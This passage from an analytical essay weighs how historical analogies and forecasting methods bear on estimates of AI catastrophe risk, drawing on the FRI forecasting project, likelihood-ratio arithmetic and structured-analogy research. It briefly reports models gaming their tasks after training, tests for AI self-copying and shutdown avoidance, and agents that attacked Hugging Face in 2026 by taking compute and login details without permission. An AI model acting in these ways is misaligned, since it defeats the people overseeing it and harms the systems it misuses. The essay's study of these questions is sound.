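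Each starting point amounts to a choice of reference class, and an old rule shows how far apart the two classes can take people. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if an outcome has occurred in $s$ of $n$ past cases, its probability in the next case is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Humans have lived through about 3,000 centuries without dying out, so with $s = 0$ and $n = 3{,}000$ the rule gives a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. A species far more intelligent than the others has appeared once. If we count the result as a disaster for the others, then $s = 1$ and $n = 1$, and the rule gives a 67% chance of disaster the next time such a species appears.

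Both numbers are illustrations, and neither is a reliable estimate. The first comes from a reference class of past centuries that couldn't include human extinction, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to count. Those centuries also lacked advanced AI. The second comes from a single case that people remember because of how it turned out.

FRI found that the starting points and the estimates went together, but not that the comparison with other species caused the high estimates. FRI had recruited the two groups because their estimates differed, and their members also differed in training and social circle. People who were already worried might find the species comparison apt for that reason. The worry and the comparison's appeal might also share a cause. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments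 help with forecasting. A taste for theory could make a person receptive to the gorilla comparison and, separately, to Bostrom's claims about goals and resources.

Peers' opinions may also influence estimates. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect reasonable trust than conformity, since people expect their peers to change their minds only if something surprising has happened. Either way, an analogy might spread through a group without each member having tested it.

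### The same disagreement on a podcast

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in public statements. They took transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often has AI researchers and executives as guests, and used three language models to break each opinion about AI into its premises. The models also supplied unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement.

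Truong and colleagues found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, which gave 1,118 pairs, and judged that 1,072 of them really disagreed. For each pair, they looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
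|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28% | 37% |
| Forecast | 15% | 27% |
| Fact | 38% | 19% |
| Definition | 4% | 17% |
| Value judgement | 15% | 1% |

The guests' disagreements almost always stemmed from different beliefs about what causes what, not about whether human extinction would be bad. Truong and colleagues saw a common theme in these causal disputes. Optimists treated AI as something people design, while pessimists treated it as something that emerges from a process nobody can fully foresee.

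Comparisons appear in these arguments as premises. The optimist Yann LeCun said that jet engines became safe through decades of gradual improvement. The models labelled this as a stated fact and the next step, that AI safety will develop in a similar way, as unstated. That step is what Bartha calls potential for generalisation, and it most needs defending. On the other side, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that releasing advanced AI for anyone to use is like distributing nuclear weapons, and the models labelled this as a fact too.

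The models placed the root of the disagreement between these two men in an earlier pair of claims, not in either comparison. LeCun thinks people can control how AI behaves by designing it well, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Their comparisons therefore look more like support for their views about control than the source of those views. But people don't necessarily come to believe the premises of an argument in the order the argument presents them, and Truong and colleagues make no claim about where anyone's opinions came from.

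The counts also need some caution. Each optimistic argument appears in up to 43 pairs, so the 1,072 disagreements are far from independent, and one talkative guest can affect many of them. The labels are imprecise too. The models classified the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, although both claims are about systems that don't exist yet.

Truong and colleagues sorted 23 causal disagreements among the guests about AI and employment, and about 70% concerned whether history is a reliable guide. The guests disagreed about whether AI is analogous to earlier machines, which destroyed many jobs and created many more.

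### What a comparison does to an estimate of 5%

If a comparison does count as evidence, its likelihood ratio determines how far it should move an estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. This figure and the ratios that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the rule for changing the odds is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}$$

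A ratio of 2 means the comparison is twice as likely to fit AI if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 2 to 19, a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%.

| What the person hears | Combined ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison that someone could find whether or not the danger is real | 1 | 5% |
| One comparison with a ratio of 2 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three independent comparisons, each with a ratio of 2 | 8 | 30% |
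| Three comparisons with a ratio of 2 that all rest on one assumption | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three independent reassuring comparisons, each with a ratio of ½ | ⅛ | 0.7% |

For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative forecasting question, in which a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% if a certain event happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. The rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. A ratio of 2 is therefore already generous for a story about gorillas, since an informative real event might only have a ratio of 3 or 4.

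Moving from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% takes a large combined likelihood ratio, about 208. Eight independent comparisons, each with a ratio of 2, would be enough, because $2^8$ is 256. The debate about AI certainly contains eight alarming comparisons, but it is much less likely to contain eight independent ones.

### Counting one assumption several times

The evolution analogy, the paperclip maximiser and the second species argument all assume that AI systems will have large-scale goals of their own, so they are not independent reasons to expect danger. Anyone who doubts this has reason to doubt all three. If one of them has already persuaded a listener of the assumption, hearing the other two should add little to the listener's estimate of the risk.

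Reassuring comparisons to Google Maps, factory electrification and jet airliners overlap too, because all three assume that people will stay in a position to notice and correct faults. Someone who treated them as three separate reasons for calm, each with a likelihood ratio of ½, would lower a 5% estimate to 0.7%. If that assumption is their only support, they should count as one reason, and the estimate should be 2.6%.

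Comparisons usually share some assumptions but not all, so the evidence they provide partly overlaps. Suppose one comparison has a likelihood ratio of 2, a second has a ratio of 1.5 after accounting for the first, and a third has a ratio of 1.2 after accounting for both. Their combined ratio is 3.6, which raises a probability of 5% to about 16%. One way to check for overlap is to suppose that an assumption is false and see which comparisons still give any reason for concern.

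Forecasts that start from the same analogy aren't independent evidence, even when they come from different people. Eleven worried experts who all started from the extinction of large mammals haven't supplied eleven separate pieces of evidence that AI is dangerous, and the same applies to eleven sceptics who all started from the slowness of change and concluded that it's safe. Averaging a group's forecasts can remove individual errors, but not one that everyone shares.

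### Choosing the comparison afterwards

Speakers can search history until they find a case that alarms or reassures their audience, depending on which they want to do. Choosing a case this way destroys most of its value as evidence.

Suppose there are 20 familiar cases with which someone might compare AI. If AI is dangerous, each has a 50% chance of fitting it in some alarming way, and if AI is safe, each has a 25% chance. A listener who picked one case at random and found that it fitted would have evidence with a ratio of 2. But a speaker who searches all 20 and reports only a success will find at least one almost every time:

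$$\frac{1-0.5^{20}}{1-0.75^{20}} \approx \frac{1.000}{0.997} \approx 1.003$$

The listener should therefore stay at 5%, even if the case the speaker found is a striking one.

The full count would be much more informative. If the cases were independent and 10 of the 20 fitted, the likelihood ratio would be about 18 and the estimate would rise from 5% to 48%. If only 5 fitted, the ratio would be about 0.07 and the estimate would fall from 5% to 0.4%. A speaker could still present those five alarming comparisons accurately, and the audience would leave more worried, even though the full list should have made them less worried.

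A defender of analogies could answer that nobody chose evolution or gorillas by searching through 20 candidates, because they are the obvious cases. This is partly right, since humans are the only example of general intelligence at the human level, and anyone who wants to know what intelligence does has no other case to study. But they still have to choose what to measure about humans. For example, the share of mammal species that died out under human dominance ranges from less than 2% to over 30%, depending on which mammals one counts.

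### When a comparison does carry evidence

A comparison is much stronger evidence when the same causal mechanism operates in both cases. If a new aircraft's cabin has sharp-cornered openings like the Comet's, an engineer has good reason to expect cracks, because repeated changes of pressure concentrate stress at the corners of any metal cabin. This is true even though only a few Comets failed, and even if the new aircraft has a different colour and route.

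For AI, the closest comparisons are between systems that developers train in similar ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training on problem-solving made models game their tasks more often, which is a reason to expect the same from the next model whose training rewards visible results. That reason becomes weaker if developers change the training, and anyone can check whether they have, whereas a comparison between AI and the Aztecs can't be checked in this way.

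Past cases can also provide evidence even if no mechanism is known, as long as somebody gathers them before knowing how they turned out. This means writing down what counts as a case, listing every case that fits, and only then looking up the results. Most people already know how famous cases ended, so it helps if one person draws up the list and another records the outcomes.

Forecasts about the near future meet this condition automatically. Most of the questions in FRI's project resolve by 2030, and both groups answered them in 2023. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations of this kind. The concerned group would worry less if years passed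 without one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acquired computing power and login details without permission. This is the sort of evidence the sceptics had asked for, but the incident doesn't settle the question, which has its own detailed conditions.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to even this question would narrow a typical gap between the groups only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They also leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts about AI in 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

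### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong developed a procedure that makes it harder to build a forecast on one convenient example. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert lists as many past situations as possible that resemble the one in question.
2. The expert rates how similar each of them is.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each past situation to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
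4. An administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast from this information, typically by taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated as most similar.

The last step matters because it stops experts from listing their analogies and then forecasting whatever they had believed beforehand.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts in which the forecasters had to predict what decisions people would make.

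| Forecasters | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts using structured analogies who thought of at least two and had direct experience with the closest one | 60% |

Experts without the procedure did little better than chance. Working together didn't improve accuracy, which fits the results of FRI's much longer discussions.

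The rise from 32% to 46% is a worthwhile gain for a method that takes so little effort, but forecasts made with it were still wrong more than half the time. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because experts who could think of several analogies and had lived through one of them probably knew more about conflicts in general, so they might have done better with any method. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, however many experts made forecasts about them.

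The procedure doesn't protect against a badly chosen question. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement, asking experts with different viewpoints to nominate situations analogous to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called its execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). The wording alone could badly bias the answers. The word "alarm" will remind people of past alarms, and probably of false ones, since people tend to call a warning that came true a warning rather than an alarm. Asking for situations analogous to "alarm about AI" would bias answers towards false alarms in the same way, while asking for situations analogous to "the arrival of a superior intelligence" would bias them towards real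 dangers.

Some of the benefit Green and Armstrong found plausibly carries over to an AI catastrophe, since listing several cases, rating them separately and letting someone else draw the conclusion should reduce selective choice of cases on any subject. The accuracy figures don't carry over. In a strike or a border dispute, the people involved choose from a few familiar options, and history contains many similar disputes. Nobody has direct experience of an AI catastrophe, so no expert could meet the conditions behind the 60% accuracy figure.

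The experts in these tests also had to pick an outcome, whereas people who argue about AI risk disagree about the size of a small probability. Picking the most likely outcome doesn't help settle that disagreement, because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% would both pick no catastrophe.

Other forecasting methods also have trouble with events like this one. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright reviewed expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and other methods, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them when an event is rare and has a large impact. They contrast these methods with scenario planning, in which an organisation prepares for several futures without forecasting which will happen. An intelligence analyst writing in *Limits of Prediction* (2019) compared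 even the most experienced analyst to someone "throwing darts" when a development is wholly new.

### Whether the probabilities deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should ignore P(doom) altogether. They considered three possible sources for such a probability. The first is a reference class of similar past events, as with car accidents, but they see no suitable class for human extinction by AI. The second is a well-tested theory, as when astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is a forecaster's personal judgement, which in their view gives a guess the appearance of a measurement.

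They added that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at estimating the chance of a unique event. In the FRI forecasts, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group, which implies a 99.88% and an 80% chance of no catastrophe. If 2100 arrives without one, the result would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25. After more than 70 years, it would still barely distinguish two forecasts that differ by a factor of about 170.

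Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is specifically about policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could be expected to accept, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject is not such a reason.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the older form of this dispute, which is about whether a unique event can have a probability. Many people doubt that it can. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it seems unique depends on the reference class chosen. Mellers and colleagues take the second view, and show that better methods can make forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate. But forecasters who answer hundreds of questions about elections and treaties soon learn how often events they thought 20% likely happen, and no one gets that feedback about extinction.

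Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, would keep the numbers but use more than one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces. One has a star on it and two are blank. Someone who asks about the star could get three reasonable answers:

- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because we know of one star among six faces.
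- **Plausibility**, what remains after we remove the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two faces are definitely blank.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, because one of the three faces we have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance. Lohn thinks that ignorance, and not randomness, accounts for most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe, so a single probability hides the most important part. He suggests asking experts to divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). In his examples, a single probability corresponds to

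$$\frac{C}{C+N}$$

which ignores $I$. An expert who says 25% might therefore mean $C = 0.25$ and $N = 0.75$, with no ignorance at all. Or the expert might mean $C = 0.001$, $N = 0.003$ and $I = 0.996$, having almost no evidence either way. A policymaker would want to know which.

This way of writing an estimate suits analogies fairly well. Someone might start with $C = 0.01$, $N = 0.49$ and $I = 0.50$ (the figures are invented), and be confident partly because they can't imagine how an AI could win. If the chess comparison persuades them that this is a bad reason, they might move to $N = 0.19$ and $I = 0.80$. Their Belief in a catastrophe stays at 1%, while its Plausibility rises from 51% to 81%. The single probability rises from 2% to 5%, which makes it look as though they have learned of a new danger, although they have only lost a reason for feeling safe.

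Lohn also suspects that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from imprecise language, and this is partly right. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the FRI project. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and complained that some arguments mixed up the two. The two groups' answers were also much closer when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years. But a fivefold difference explains little of the 170-fold gap between the groups, and both were answering a precisely defined question. Asking for three numbers instead of one also may not make the task easier for an expert who has trouble choosing a number.

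The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who make decisions can't avoid judging probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Mellers and colleagues note that beliefs about unique events underlie policies such as raising the minimum wage or reducing a nuclear stockpile. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that a government counts as a $10 trillion loss. The measure is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower.

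The reply is correct, but the government's choice implies only that its probability is below a threshold, and it may have rejected the measure for a different reason, such as doubting that it would work. The need for a probability also does not make any particular estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that every policy involves some judgement about risk and still prefer measures that would be useful under many forecasts.

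How much the dispute matters depends on what the measure costs. At $10 billion, even the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% is just high enough to justify it. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. At $1 trillion, the probability would have to be at least 10% to justify the measure, so the concerned group would support it and the sceptics would oppose it. A government would then have to choose between two estimates that it couldn't check.
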